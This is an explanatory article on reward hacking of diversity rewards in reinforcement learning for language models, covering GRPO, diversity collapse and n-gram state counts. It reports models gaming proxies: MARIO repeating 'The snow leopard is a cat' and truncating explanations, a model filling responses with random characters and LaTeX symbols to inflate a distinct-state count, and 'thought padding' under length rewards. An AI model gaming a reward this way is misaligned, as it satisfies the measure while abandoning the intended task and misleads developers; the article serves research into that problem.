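# Reward hacking of diversity scores in reinforcement learning for language models

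## Rewarding variety in language models: the background

In reinforcement learning, a program makes an attempt, receives a score, and then changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers now routinely use it to make large language models, the systems behind chatbots, better at mathematics and programming. This raises accuracy but usually narrows the range of answers, so that a model that could once solve a problem in several ways comes to favour one or two. To counter this, researchers add a *diversity reward*, a bonus for outputs that score as varied, to the reward for quality or correctness.

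No program measures meaningful variety directly, so a bonus for variety has to reward something countable, such as the number of different word sequences or equations. A model can raise that number by writing text that varies on the surface but contains no new idea. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward as the computer calculates it without doing what the designers meant to encourage.

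### How the training works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one, so the same prompt can produce many different responses. In reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe in its plainest form, a fixed rule checks how each response ends. If the final number matches the known solution, or the code passes its tests, the response earns 1; otherwise it earns 0. One round of training then goes as follows:

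1. The training program picks a prompt, say a mathematics problem.
2. The model writes a *group* of responses to it, often eight or sixteen. Each response is a *rollout*.
3. The rule gives every rollout its reward.
4. The algorithm compares the rewards within the group and adjusts the model's parameters, so that above-average rollouts become more probable and below-average ones less so.

The standard recipe for step 4 is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how much reward to expect; GRPO simply uses the group's average as the baseline. Each rollout receives an *advantage*:

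Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives each correct rollout an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing.

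A later algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), calculates the advantage in the same way as GRPO. As *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains, GRPO compares the new and old probabilities of each token, while GSPO compares those of the whole response. In both, all the tokens of a rollout share one advantage, so a correct answer also reinforces any rambling that came before it.

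The formula has a consequence for anyone who adds a bonus to r. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct, and a diversity reward pays four of them an extra 0.01 and the other four nothing. The standard deviation is now 0.005, and the advantages come out at +1 and −1, exactly what they would be if four answers had been right and four wrong. A bonus that looks negligible beside the main reward can thus steer the whole update on problems that the model already solves. (Some variants of GRPO drop the division by s, and there a small bonus stays small.)

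### Why the outputs narrow

A reward for correct answers does not depend on the method used. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, compare it to a teacher who gives full marks to every pupil with the right answer, regardless of how they reached it. For over 80% of the prompts they tested, they found no statistically significant link between how much two responses differed in content and how much their rewards differed.

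Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, makes this point precisely with a toy problem that has five possible outputs. The untrained model gives the three correct outputs probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and the two wrong ones 25% each. A model that always produces the first correct output has an expected reward of 1, but so does a model that produces all three in their original proportions, at 20%, 44% and 36%, so the reward does not favour the more varied model.

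Indifference alone would only let variety drift, but sampling drives it down. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which correct solutions that are already probable are sampled more often, so they are rewarded more often and become more probable still. For example, if a model uses one valid method in 30% of its responses and another in 3%, the first appears between two and three times on average in a group of eight, while the second is absent from 78% of groups, and training can't reinforce a method in a group where it doesn't appear. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that problems with no correct rollout supply no successful reasoning to reinforce, and that rare solutions the original model did have can disappear.

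Many recipes include a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its original probabilities. In principle this should protect variety. Dymetman proves that as the weight of the penalty shrinks towards zero, the ideal solution is the second model of the toy example, which keeps all the correct outputs in proportion. The proof assumes that the network can represent that ideal, and real networks generally cannot. Among imperfect candidates, the most accurate one scores highest when the penalty is small enough. In the same toy problem, a candidate that puts 88% of its probability on a single answer and is correct 98% of the time then scores higher than one that nearly preserves the proportions but is correct 93% of the time. A problem with five outputs is little evidence of how large the effect is in a real model, but it is a reason not to treat the penalty as a guarantee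 of variety, and some recent recipes leave the penalty out.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) surveys several other explanations, including a decline in the randomness of token choice and biases in which correct answers get selected and reinforced. These are compatible with the sampling cycle, and nobody seems to have determined how much each contributes.

### What the narrowing costs

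Researchers call this loss *diversity collapse*, and the usual way to detect it is a measure called *Pass@k*: the probability that at least one of k responses to a problem is correct. If a single response is correct with probability p, and the responses are independent, then

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, so Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Rare successes count for more as k grows. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average, its score on that problem is 1% under Pass@1 and 92% under Pass@256.

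In 2025 Yue and colleagues compared Pass@k for models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts, was small, but the original models solved more as k grew. With a 32-billion-parameter model on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the original solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Because more attempts also allow more lucky guesses, the researchers manually checked the original model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25. They concluded that training had mostly made existing solutions easier to reach, while losing some of them.

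The first half of that conclusion is disputed. In their overtraining study, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through its training problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, Pass@256 on two hard test sets fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, while Pass@1 barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%. But they argue that a fall in Pass@256 cannot show that training taught the model nothing new. A problem solved in one of eight rollouts already has a Pass@256 of almost 1, assuming 1/8 is the true success rate, so further training on it can only reinforce what the model already does. When they restricted updates to problems without a single success, Pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Their rule gives a reward of −1 for a wrong answer, so even a group of failures can push the model away from what it tried. Ordinary training also made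 some problems solvable that the original model had failed 256 times, although the model stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before.

Pass@k counts solved problems, so a model could use fewer methods without lowering its score. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted methods directly in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, using a language model to sort correct solutions by approach. Sixteen correct answers from a 3-billion-parameter model covered an average of 2.30 approaches before training and 1.79 after GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 1.96 to 1.76. Pass@32, measured on a different set of problems, rose for both models. A rise in Pass@k at moderate k therefore does not prove that a model has kept its range of methods.

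Even when a model's answers are right, a smaller range of approaches matters to anyone who samples repeatedly and then votes or picks the best. Lee and colleagues assembled sets of candidate solutions of equal size and equal expected quality that differed only in how many approaches they covered. The sets with more approaches gave better results for all three models tested, but in a related experiment, training a model to seek several approaches helped mainly on problems where it could carry the alternatives through.

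Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, make the much stronger claim that narrowing eventually destroys accuracy as well. Across two model families and five training recipes, including GRPO and GSPO, they observed accuracy climb and then drop abruptly late in training. They explain the drop by combining two theorems. The first is that, under certain conditions on learning rate and response length, training moves nearly all probability onto a single strategy. The second is that good accuracy requires a minimum number of usable strategies. They define a "strategy" in terms of gradients, as a set of responses that updates make more or less likely together, though on one benchmark these sets matched recognisable solution methods well. They observed the drop in accuracy directly, but it is less certain that lost strategies caused it. The most direct support is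 that a training method designed to preserve several strategies stayed stable where the others collapsed, but that method also gives the model hints written by another language model, and the hints may account for some of the stability.

The same thing happens outside mathematics. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recommend a city to visit, then sampled it 100 times. When the reward was for quality alone, the model came to recommend the same city over and over. They list other drawbacks of this lack of variety, including poorer personalisation and less exploration of new strategies during training.

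### Scores for variety

A diversity reward requires a numerical score, and researchers have tried several kinds. Most are based on *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, or on *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that those with similar meanings lie close together. The examples below treat whole words as tokens.

| Score | What it computes | Small example |
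|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | Different n-grams divided by all n-grams in a text | "The cat saw the cat" has four 2-grams, three of them different: 0.75 |
| BLEU overlap | The n-grams that one answer shares with another; less overlap counts as more variety | "Add 3 to both sides" and "add 3 to each side" share two of their four 2-grams |
| Embedding distance | How far apart the embeddings of two answers lie | "The dog slept" lies near "the hound was asleep" and far from "interest rates rose" |
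| Distinct equations | Different equations divided by all equations in a set of answers | One answer has x + 2 = 5 and x = 3; another has x + 2 = 5, x = 5 − 2 and x = 3. Three of the five differ: 0.6 |
| Judge clusters | The number of groups into which a second language model sorts the answers by method | Three answers factor a quadratic and one completes the square: 2 |

These scores often move together. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares a Qwen-2.5-Instruct model's correct answers on GSM8K before and after GRPO. The answers became less diverse by three measures. The distinct-equation score fell from 0.59 to 0.38, a score built on distinct n-grams from 0.45 to 0.29, and embedding diversity from 0.032 to 0.016.

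The two scores can also move in opposite directions. Another training method in the same comparison, labelled "Unlikely", raised embedding diversity to 0.100, three times the original model's value, but lowered the n-gram score to 0.24, below the score under GRPO. Whether this training made the model more varied therefore depends on which score is used.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Each of these scores is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing somebody wants. Such proxies work tolerably well in ordinary writing. A pupil who solves a problem by two methods will usually write down different equations, so more equations tend to mean more methods when pupils get no credit for the equations themselves. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure that tracks a goal well tends to stop tracking it once it becomes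 the target. Reinforcement learning is unusually likely to weaken the link between measure and goal because it reinforces any text that raises the score, including kinds of text that nobody had in mind when choosing the measure. Wang and colleagues use the law to explain why directly maximising the number of distinct states in a model's reasoning led to reward hacking.

*Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) is an early example that predates GRPO and is easy to misremember as a case of a gamed diversity score. It presented MARIO, a method for teaching a small language model to write a short explanation before it answers a question. The training only resembled reinforcement learning. The model generated explanations, a program sorted them into bins by reward and tagged each bin, and the model learned which kind of text went with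 each tag. At test time, the tag for the top bin prompted the model to write its best explanations.

A side experiment rewarded factual correctness, which was estimated by giving the explanation to a larger model and taking its probability of answering "yes, this is correct". This was the reward the model gamed. For the question of whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote, "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat." The repeated statement is true but irrelevant to swimming.

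To discourage repetition, Ramnath and colleagues added a second reward for lexical variety, which multiplies together the shares of distinct 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams. Counted in words, the leopard explanation scores about 0.22, so its repetition would now earn little of this reward. The model then began to produce incomplete explanations. Asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to suffer hypothermia, it only defined hypothermia. Ramnath and colleagues give one example of each failure and no rates, so it is unclear how common either was. But the formula does favor stopping early, because any text that repeats no pair of words gets the full score of 1, and the easiest way to avoid repetition is to write one sentence.

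## Counting distinct states in a chain of thought

Ramnath and colleagues rewarded the ratio of distinct word sequences to all word sequences, which favours short text. Wang and colleagues instead wanted a model to write a long *chain of thought*, the working that comes before a final answer, and to fill it with different ideas. They tried rewarding a plain count of the different things in the working, which keeps growing for as long as the text keeps changing. The model learned to raise the count with random characters and stray symbols from LaTeX, the code used for typesetting formulas.

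### Exploring within one response

The variety discussed so far is between responses to the same prompt, but a single response can also contain several attempts. Setlur (2025), in *e3*, calls this *in-context exploration*. The model uses its available tokens to propose an answer, check it and refine it, or to test several hypotheses before committing to one. For example, a model asked for the smallest positive whole number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5 might guess 13, notice that 13 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, and then try 3 and 8 in order, finding that 8 meets both conditions.

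This works because checking an answer is often easier for a model than producing one. The e3 recipe uses this gap. It also pushes the model away from failed attempts, which lengthens the search, and matches the difficulty of the training problems to the number of tokens allowed. The recipe is meant to produce a model that keeps improving on hard problems when it can think for longer than it did in training. Setlur reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way had high Pass@1 scores and improved on the original model's Pass@k.

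That recipe does not measure how much exploration a response contains. Wang and colleagues wanted a measure they could track during training and, if possible, reward.

### From raw states to n-grams

Counting distinct states comes from an older branch of reinforcement learning, in which a program finds its way around a maze or a video game. The program counts its visits to each *state*, or distinct situation, and gets a bonus for reaching rarely visited ones, typically proportional to 1/√N after N visits. The number of different states it has reached is its *state coverage*.

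When a language model chooses its next token, its state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. Every new token therefore creates a state that the response has never been in before, whereas a program exploring a maze can return to the same room by a different route. If the model writes "x = 2" on line three and again on line nine, the two states differ because the second includes the first "x = 2" and all the text in between. A response of 5,000 tokens passes through 5,000 raw states whether it is a proof or the word "the" written 5,000 times, so counting raw states only measures length.

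To get a useful count, somebody has to decide which differences to ignore. This decision is the *state abstraction*. Wang and colleagues chose to ignore everything except the last n tokens, and set n to 10. Two moments in a response then count as the same state if the ten most recent tokens are identical. If yₜ is the token at position t, the abstract state at that position is

φ(t) = (yₜ₋ₙ₊₁, …, yₜ)

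which is simply the n-gram ending there. The *distinct-state count*, C, is the number of different n-grams in the response. The *distinct-state ratio*, R, divides that count by the length of the response in tokens, L:

R = C / L

A response of L tokens contains L − n + 1 complete n-grams, so C cannot exceed that number. A short response therefore has a low maximum C, however inventive it is.

A program can compute the count in one pass through the text, without a second model to read the answers. This matters because Wang and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 128 prompts, so each batch had 1,024 long texts to score.

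### A small example

The table compares three short texts using n = 2, where each word, number or symbol counts as one token.

| Text | Length L | Count C | Ratio R |
|---|---|---|---|
| so x = 2 so x = 2 so x = 2 | 12 | 4 | 0.33 |
| so so x x = = 2 2 so = x 2 | 12 | 11 | 0.92 |
| x + 3 = 5 so x = 2 check 2 + 3 = 5 | 15 | 11 | 0.73 |

The top row repeats one statement three times. Its eleven 2-grams include only four distinct ones ("so x", "x =", "= 2" and "2 so"), and both scores are correctly low. The middle row contains the same twelve tokens in a meaningless order. No 2-gram occurs twice, so the row gets the highest count possible for its length.

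The bottom row solves an equation and checks the result. The check repeats "+ 3", "3 =" and "= 5" from the original equation, as any check of that equation must, so the row has the same count as the nonsense despite being three tokens longer, and a lower ratio. If the solution stopped before the check, all eight of its 2-grams would be different, so the repeated pairs come entirely from the kind of verification that in-context exploration is supposed to encourage.

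Other scores in the same family share this weakness. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) defines *n-gram diversity* as the sum of the shares of distinct n-grams for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The shuffled tokens, though nonsense, again score highest, with 3.33 out of a possible 4, compared with 3.08 for the checked solution and 1.54 for the repeated statement.

A good reason to reward C rather than R is that distinct n-gram ratios tend to fall as texts get longer. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) tested the ordinary ratio on sentences from film subtitles and on artificial sentences whose words all came from one fixed probability distribution, scoring a set of 2,000 sentences at each length. The ratio fell sharply with length in both cases. Word choice in the artificial sentences did not depend on length, so the fall came from the formula. A longer text repeats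 more of the common words, and each repeat adds to the total but not to the number of distinct items. The effect should be weaker for 10-grams, which seldom recur by chance. Rewarding a plain count still removes the incentive to stop early, but it creates an incentive to keep writing, whether or not the additional text is about the problem.

### The score of random text

The next figures are calculated from the actual training settings (10-grams and a limit of 8,192 tokens per response), not measured in an experiment.

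Suppose a response consists of 8,192 random digits, each of them one token. It contains 8,183 10-grams. Any two of these match with a probability of 1 in 10 billion, and there are about 33 million pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is

(8,183 × 8,182 / 2) × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.003

More than 99.6% of all possible strings of 8,192 digits contain no repeated 10-gram. Each of these has a count of 8,183, the maximum for that length, and a ratio of 99.9%. A model that drifts into writing random digits therefore doesn't need to find a special sequence to get the maximum count.

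A random sequence can also score highly with only four different tokens instead of ten digits. The "so", "x", "=" and "2" of the example above, for instance, can form about a million different 10-grams, so a full-length response would be expected to repeat only about 32 of its 10-grams and still get 99.6% of the maximum score. A predictable sequence can get a perfect score too. If a model writes "1000,1001,1002" and keeps counting until it runs out of tokens, with one token for each digit and comma, every 10-gram includes at least one complete number, so no 10-gram recurs.

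Valid mathematical reasoning scores lower whenever it has to repeat earlier text. If a solution copies a 30-token formula from an earlier line, only nine of the thirty 10-grams that end inside the copy are new, because they overlap the text just before it. Thirty random digits in the same place would add thirty new states. In discussing how strictly to penalize repetition, Wang and colleagues note that mathematical reasoning needs some of it, for example to restate variables.

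Reasoning that never repeats itself also adds one state per token, the same as noise, so the count can't be used to distinguish them. But such reasoning is much harder to sustain. A model working on a school algebra problem may have nothing useful left to add after 600 tokens. To raise the count further, it has to write something else, and random characters are among the few kinds of text that can continue for thousands of tokens with almost no risk of repetition.

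### Paying the model for the count

In an experiment described in an appendix, Wang and colleagues used C directly as a reward signal to train a model with GSPO, an algorithm that treats each response as a unit. They compared this with ordinary GSPO and with GSPO using the reward they eventually adopted, which combines a length incentive with a penalty for repetition. The curves cover about 600 training steps and show the count, the ratio, response length and accuracy.

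The count of distinct states rose steeply at first, as intended. Soon afterwards the model began to produce text that Wang and colleagues call "semantically hollow but structurally diverse", such as random permutations of characters and LaTeX symbols unrelated to the problem. Accuracy dropped significantly. They call this reward hacking and give it as their reason for seeking a less direct way to broaden state coverage.

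They do not give a figure for the drop, but the plot axes give a rough idea of its size. The accuracy axis is marked from 15% to 60%, whereas the axes for other runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, the 4-billion-parameter model they used most, are marked from 32%. This suggests that accuracy in the collapsed run fell well below the level at which training normally starts, although the appendix does not name the model and an axis is poor evidence for an exact value. The axis for the count is marked up to 4,000, about half of what a full-length response of pure noise would score. If that is any guide, the average response never became 8,192 tokens of pure noise. Responses may have mixed reasoning with noise, or some may have been much worse than others.

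A model could in principle earn both rewards by solving the problem, padding the solution with random characters and then stating its answer, so the fall in accuracy needs explaining. One likely cause is the length limit. A response that is still producing symbols at token 8,192 never reaches a final answer, and the checking rule marks it wrong. Another is that the model has to write its answer with the random characters in its context, which then looks very little like the worked solutions it learned from. The published account does not separate these possibilities.

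A fall in accuracy alone would not be enough to diagnose reward hacking, because Huang and colleagues saw accuracy drop abruptly in long GSPO runs that had no diversity reward. The strings of random characters are stronger evidence, since one would expect them from a model rewarded for new 10-grams, and the count had risen sharply just beforehand.

### Details that are missing from the experiment

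What the collapse means depends on the weight of C relative to correctness, which the appendix does not give. If the count was added unscaled, a correct solution with 1,500 distinct states would earn 1,501 and a wrong one with 1,510 would earn 1,510, so correctness would hardly matter. If the count was divided by the maximum length, the same correct solution would earn 1.18, more than the 1.00 for a wrong answer made of 8,183 states of noise. A collapse under the unscaled version would therefore be as much evidence about careless weighting as about counting n-grams.

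Lowering the weight on the count would help only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If all eight responses to a problem are wrong, they differ only in their counts, and the weight cancels out, just as the size of a small bonus does when all eight are right. If seven failed attempts have 1,500 distinct states each and the eighth has 2,500 because it broke into random symbols halfway through, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, whether the weight is 1 or one in a million. Such groups are common on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 8% of the time, about half of its groups of eight contain no correct answer. A lower weight would probably have slowed the collapse but not prevented it.

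It is also unclear from the appendix whether incorrect responses could receive the reward for distinct states. If only correct responses were eligible, a group of eight incorrect ones would have had equal rewards and provided no training signal, and noise would have increased the reward only in responses with a correct answer.

Wang and colleagues also left the KL penalty out of all their training. The starting model gives a very low probability to a long run of random characters, so the penalty for drifting towards them would have been large. How much protection this would have given depends on the penalty's weight, and nobody has published the same experiment with the penalty included.

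Wang and colleagues show one curve for the direct reward. They do not report how many runs they made, what share of responses contained hollow text, or whether accuracy improved for a while before it fell. A reward that helps for 100 steps and then fails could still be useful if training is stopped in time.

Later material does not fill the gaps. *Learn to Explore In-Context via Reinforcement Learning* appears to be a revised version of the same work for the ICML conference. Its abstract reports the same headline result but does not mention the collapse, and it calls direct optimisation of state coverage "intractable". That is a fair description if state coverage means the number of different ideas in a response, which no simple program can count. It does not fit C, which is easy to compute and which the model raised quickly. The README for the public code mentions training scripts for GRPO,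 GSPO and the versions with the adopted reward, but none for the run that rewarded C directly, so anyone repeating that run would have to guess at the settings.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can find this exploit within a few hundred steps, but weak evidence of how often this would happen with other weights, other models or a penalty for drifting.

### Choosing the length of the n-gram

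Ten tokens may have been the wrong window length. Wang and colleagues compared n = 6, 10 and 15, but with the reward they adopted, not the direct one. The count and the ratio showed the same broad trends at all three settings, but what the measure picked up differed. The table lists their observations with two further calculations.

| n | What Wang and colleagues observed | Expected repeats in 8,192 random digits | Changes that make a copied passage count as new |
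|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Repeated LaTeX formatting often counts as redundancy | about 33 | one token in 6 |
| 10 | Their preferred compromise | about 0.003 | one token in 10 |
| 15 | Repetitive reasoning still gets a high count | about 0.00000003 | one token in 15 |

A 6-gram is short enough to fit inside a piece of formatting, and mathematical answers repeat the same LaTeX commands for every fraction or new line. A reward based on 6-grams would therefore penalise a solution for being properly typeset. Wang and colleagues describe this as noise in the reward signal.

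At n = 15, by contrast, two passages can make the same point in almost the same words and still share no run of fifteen tokens. Changing one token alters every n-gram that contains it, so if a model copies a paragraph and replaces every fifteenth token with something new, none of the old 15-grams survives. The measure then counts the copy as entirely new reasoning, although fewer than 7% of the tokens have changed. The last column of the table shows the share of tokens the model has to change, which rises to 10% at n = 10 and about 17% at n = 6.

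Wang and colleagues conclude that 10-grams capture logical steps while filtering out trivial syntactic patterns. They base this on examples they inspected and on the similar trends, and do not report checking the count against human counts of the different steps in a solution. Ten may well be the best of the three for following an ordinary training run, but a ten-token window covers only about as much text as "so x is equal to 2 and y is equal", which is one complete statement and part of the next.

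The choice of window length n makes hardly any difference when a model is rewarded for the number of distinct n-grams. Even at n = 6, 8,192 random digits get 99.6% of the maximum score. The window would have to shrink to three tokens to penalize random digits, because ten digits can form only 1,000 different 3-grams. But ordinary prose and algebra repeat three-token phrases all the time, so their scores would also fall sharply. The model could also avoid the penalty by using more symbols. With 1,000 different tokens, it can form a million different pairs, so random text would get 99.6% of the maximum even at n = 2.

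Lengthening the n-gram window does not help either, because it raises the score of noise and makes repetition easier to disguise. An n-gram count depends only on whether strings are identical, so no choice of n lets it measure whether a string is relevant to the problem. For example, a well-formatted solution loses points for redundancy when it repeats LaTeX symbols, but the same symbols in a useless new order gain points as new states.

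N-gram scores measure diversity of meaning poorly even when no model is being trained to raise them. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) asked crowdworkers to write sets of responses that varied a great deal in wording. In half of the conditions the workers also had to vary the content, and in the other half they had to keep it much the same. A score based on distinct n-grams separated the two kinds of set poorly. Human ratings of diversity separated them well, and better than scores computed by neural networks did.

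The same work then built a harder benchmark by selecting sets for which the distinct n-gram score had no correlation with variety of content. Because the sets were selected this way, the zero correlation does not show how badly n-gram scores do in general. On one task from this benchmark, human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the true category, and the best neural score, which compares sentence embeddings, reached 0.6. The human result shows that readers could still recognise differences in content that counting word sequences did not detect.

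## Replacing the count with a length target and a repetition penalty

Rewarding the distinct-state count had produced random characters, so Wang and colleagues built a reward from length and repetition instead. Their recipe, Length-Incentivized Exploration (LIE), lowers the reward of a wrong answer that is too short, and of any answer that repeats itself too often. A long response with little repetition must contain many distinct states, so they hoped to raise the count without rewarding it directly.

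### The argument for rewarding length

The argument starts from the limit that length sets on the count C: 3,000 distinct states take at least 3,009 tokens. The next step is that models rarely produce long responses. At every position a model gives some probability to a special token that ends the response. Wang and colleagues prove that if this probability is never lower than some value ε, then the probability of a response of exactly L tokens is below

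(1 − ε)ᴸ⁻¹

which shrinks exponentially as L grows. Suppose the chance of stopping is 0.1% at every token. Then 37% of responses run past 1,000 tokens, but only 0.7% run past 5,000. Training can reinforce only what the model samples, so a line of reasoning that needs 5,000 tokens would almost never benefit. They call this the "Shallow Exploration Trap".

The proof is correct, but we can learn little from it about real models. The stopping probability must be at least ε at every position, including the middle of a formula, where a model almost never stops. If the lowest stopping probability at any position is one in ten billion, the bound for 8,192 tokens is above 99.9999%, so it rules out almost nothing.

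The better evidence comes from ordinary training runs. Under GRPO, response length and accuracy levelled off together. Under GSPO, length kept growing, but very slowly. However, *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that GSPO's loss function is biased with respect to length and can make responses collapse to short ones, and it proposes a corrected version. Part of a length reward's benefit under GSPO may therefore come from offsetting this bias. The recipe also helped under GRPO, so the bias can't explain all of its benefit.

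Wang and colleagues also report a correlation above 0.96 between length and the count. The two will rise together in almost any run where the distinct-state ratio R changes much less than the length, so the correlation is less informative than it sounds and would be just as high if the extra tokens contained no new ideas.

In the same runs, R tended to fall as responses grew longer, because the model filled some of the extra space with repetition. The second part of the recipe therefore penalizes repetition.

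### The two terms

The length term applies only to wrong answers. Each training problem has a target length:

target = reference length + ΔL

The target length is the reference length, which is how long the model's response was before training, plus ΔL, the extra length that the designers want. A wrong answer shorter than the target loses η for each missing token, where η is 0.3/9,000, or about 0.00003. Wrong answers that reach the target and correct answers of any length lose nothing.

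For example, if the untrained model wrote 1,000 tokens and ΔL is 500, the target is 1,500. A wrong answer of 1,200 tokens is 300 short and loses 0.01. The term is called a reward, but it is never positive, so a model can at best avoid a deduction.

The repetition term applies to both right and wrong answers. It imposes a penalty when the same state occurs more than Θ times, where Θ is 10 by default. The penalty's weight, β, is 0.6.

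The printed formula for this term multiplies one indicator for each state, which is 1 if the state occurs more than ten times and 0 otherwise, so the penalty would apply only if *every* state in the response occurred more than ten times. A response that opened with one ordinary sentence and then wrote the same line 200 times would receive no penalty, because the 10-grams in its first sentence occur once.

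The code probably doesn't work this way. The penalty had visible effects in training, and the accompanying text describes a conventional repetition penalty, so the intention was probably to deduct a fixed amount as soon as any one state passes the threshold. The public repository's README gives the total reward and describes the last term as discouraging repetitive tokens, but it doesn't explain how the program combines the states.

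The weight β is also ambiguous. It appears both inside the repetition term and where that term enters the total, so on a literal reading the deduction is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The calculations below assume a single deduction of 0.6 per response.

Under either reading of β, the recipe scores correct answers above wrong ones. A correct answer with too much repetition still earns 0.4, while a wrong answer earns at most 0. The reward for distinct states did not guarantee this ordering.

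### What the recipe achieved

The main tests used Qwen3 base models of three sizes. The in-domain score averages results on five sets of mathematics problems, most from competitions, and the out-of-domain score averages results on three tests of science and general knowledge. All figures are percentages.

| Model size | In-domain, GSPO | In-domain, GSPO with LIE | Out-of-domain, GSPO | Out-of-domain, GSPO with LIE |
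|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 30.6 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 52.8 |
| 4 billion | 49.4 | 53.8 | 66.1 | 67.6 |
| 8 billion | 56.3 | 58.8 | 70.5 | 73.4 |

The in-domain gains are 7.6, 4.4 and 2.5 points, so the smallest model gained the most. Two other models also improved in mathematics: a post-trained Qwen3-4B from 68.2 to 70.2, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 22.6 to 25.6.

The study's text and tables disagree on the out-of-domain results for the 4-billion-parameter model. According to the text, LIE raised the average from 62.7 to 67.1, a gain of 4.4 points, but the tables give 66.1 and 67.6, a gain of 1.5. The tables are the better source because their averages match the three individual scores beside them. One of those scores, on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, fell by a point.

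The repository's summary lists gains of 4.4 points in-domain and 2.7 out-of-domain, but these come from different algorithms. The in-domain figure is from GSPO, and the out-of-domain figure is from plain GRPO, which gained 3.3 points in-domain. With clip-higher, a GRPO variant that lets training raise the probability of unlikely tokens by more in one step, the in-domain average rose by 2.7 points and the out-of-domain average did not change.

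The largest single gain for the 4-billion model under GSPO was on AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition exam, where the score rose from 20.5 to 26.7, or about two more problems solved per attempt. Under plain GRPO, the score on the same exam fell from 18.7 to 16.4. Each AIME score averages 32 attempts, which reduces the noise from sampling but not the variation between training runs, and the tables give no spread across repeated runs. Gains at three sizes and in two model families make the overall improvement fairly convincing, but a difference of a point or two on one benchmark is not convincing by itself.

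The models trained with LIE also made better use of additional tokens. In tests that allowed up to 32,000 tokens, about four times the training limit, their accuracy kept rising as the allowance grew, while the ordinary models' accuracy levelled off or fell.

None of this directly shows that the longer responses contain more ideas, since accuracy could rise for other reasons. Wang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 to examine the reasoning in two further ways. In the first, Claude counted four kinds of behaviour. Backtracking rose from 103 instances to 121, verification from 87 to 123, setting subgoals from 101 to 114 and enumerating cases from 50 to 63. But these totals are not adjusted for length, and longer responses have more room for all four behaviours.

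In the second, Claude turned responses to AIME problems into graphs of their reasoning steps. Over 40 samples, the average depth (the longest chain of steps) rose from 13.8 to 14.75, and the average width (how many branches leave a step) rose from 2.15 to 2.30. Wang and colleagues take the extra width as a sign that the model was doing more than padding its responses. This is their most relevant evidence, because branches are closer to alternative ideas than 10-grams are, but the increase is 7% in a small sample and relies on one model's graphs.

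They also show one problem where the ordinary model worked straight through to a wrong answer, 324. The model trained with LIE tried a second approach using polar coordinates, checked its work, found a calculation error and reached the correct answer, 540. The recipe is meant to produce this behaviour, but a single chosen example doesn't show how common it is.

### Each term on its own

With the length term alone, the model wrote far more, and both the count and accuracy rose. But R dropped sharply because much of the additional text was repetition, which Wang and colleagues call "thought padding". A model can therefore pad its answers to satisfy a reward and still get better at mathematics, at least for a while, although accuracy fell when they rewarded the count itself.

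With the repetition term alone, R stayed high and responses stayed short. A short response rarely repeats any 10-gram eleven times, so the model could avoid the penalty without exploring.

Models are known to pad their answers when rewarded for length. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that, given enough training, lengthened its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. Adding an n-gram penalty shortened its responses and improved results on later tests. The pressure to repeat was strongest when training accuracy was low, and containing it then took a stronger penalty. This is relevant to LIE, whose length term applies only to wrong answers and so also pushes hardest where the model is failing.

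That penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens themselves. A single deduction for the whole response worked less well, presumably because it didn't indicate where the repetition was. As its formula is written, LIE uses a single deduction, which GSPO then spreads over every token of the response, including the useful ones.

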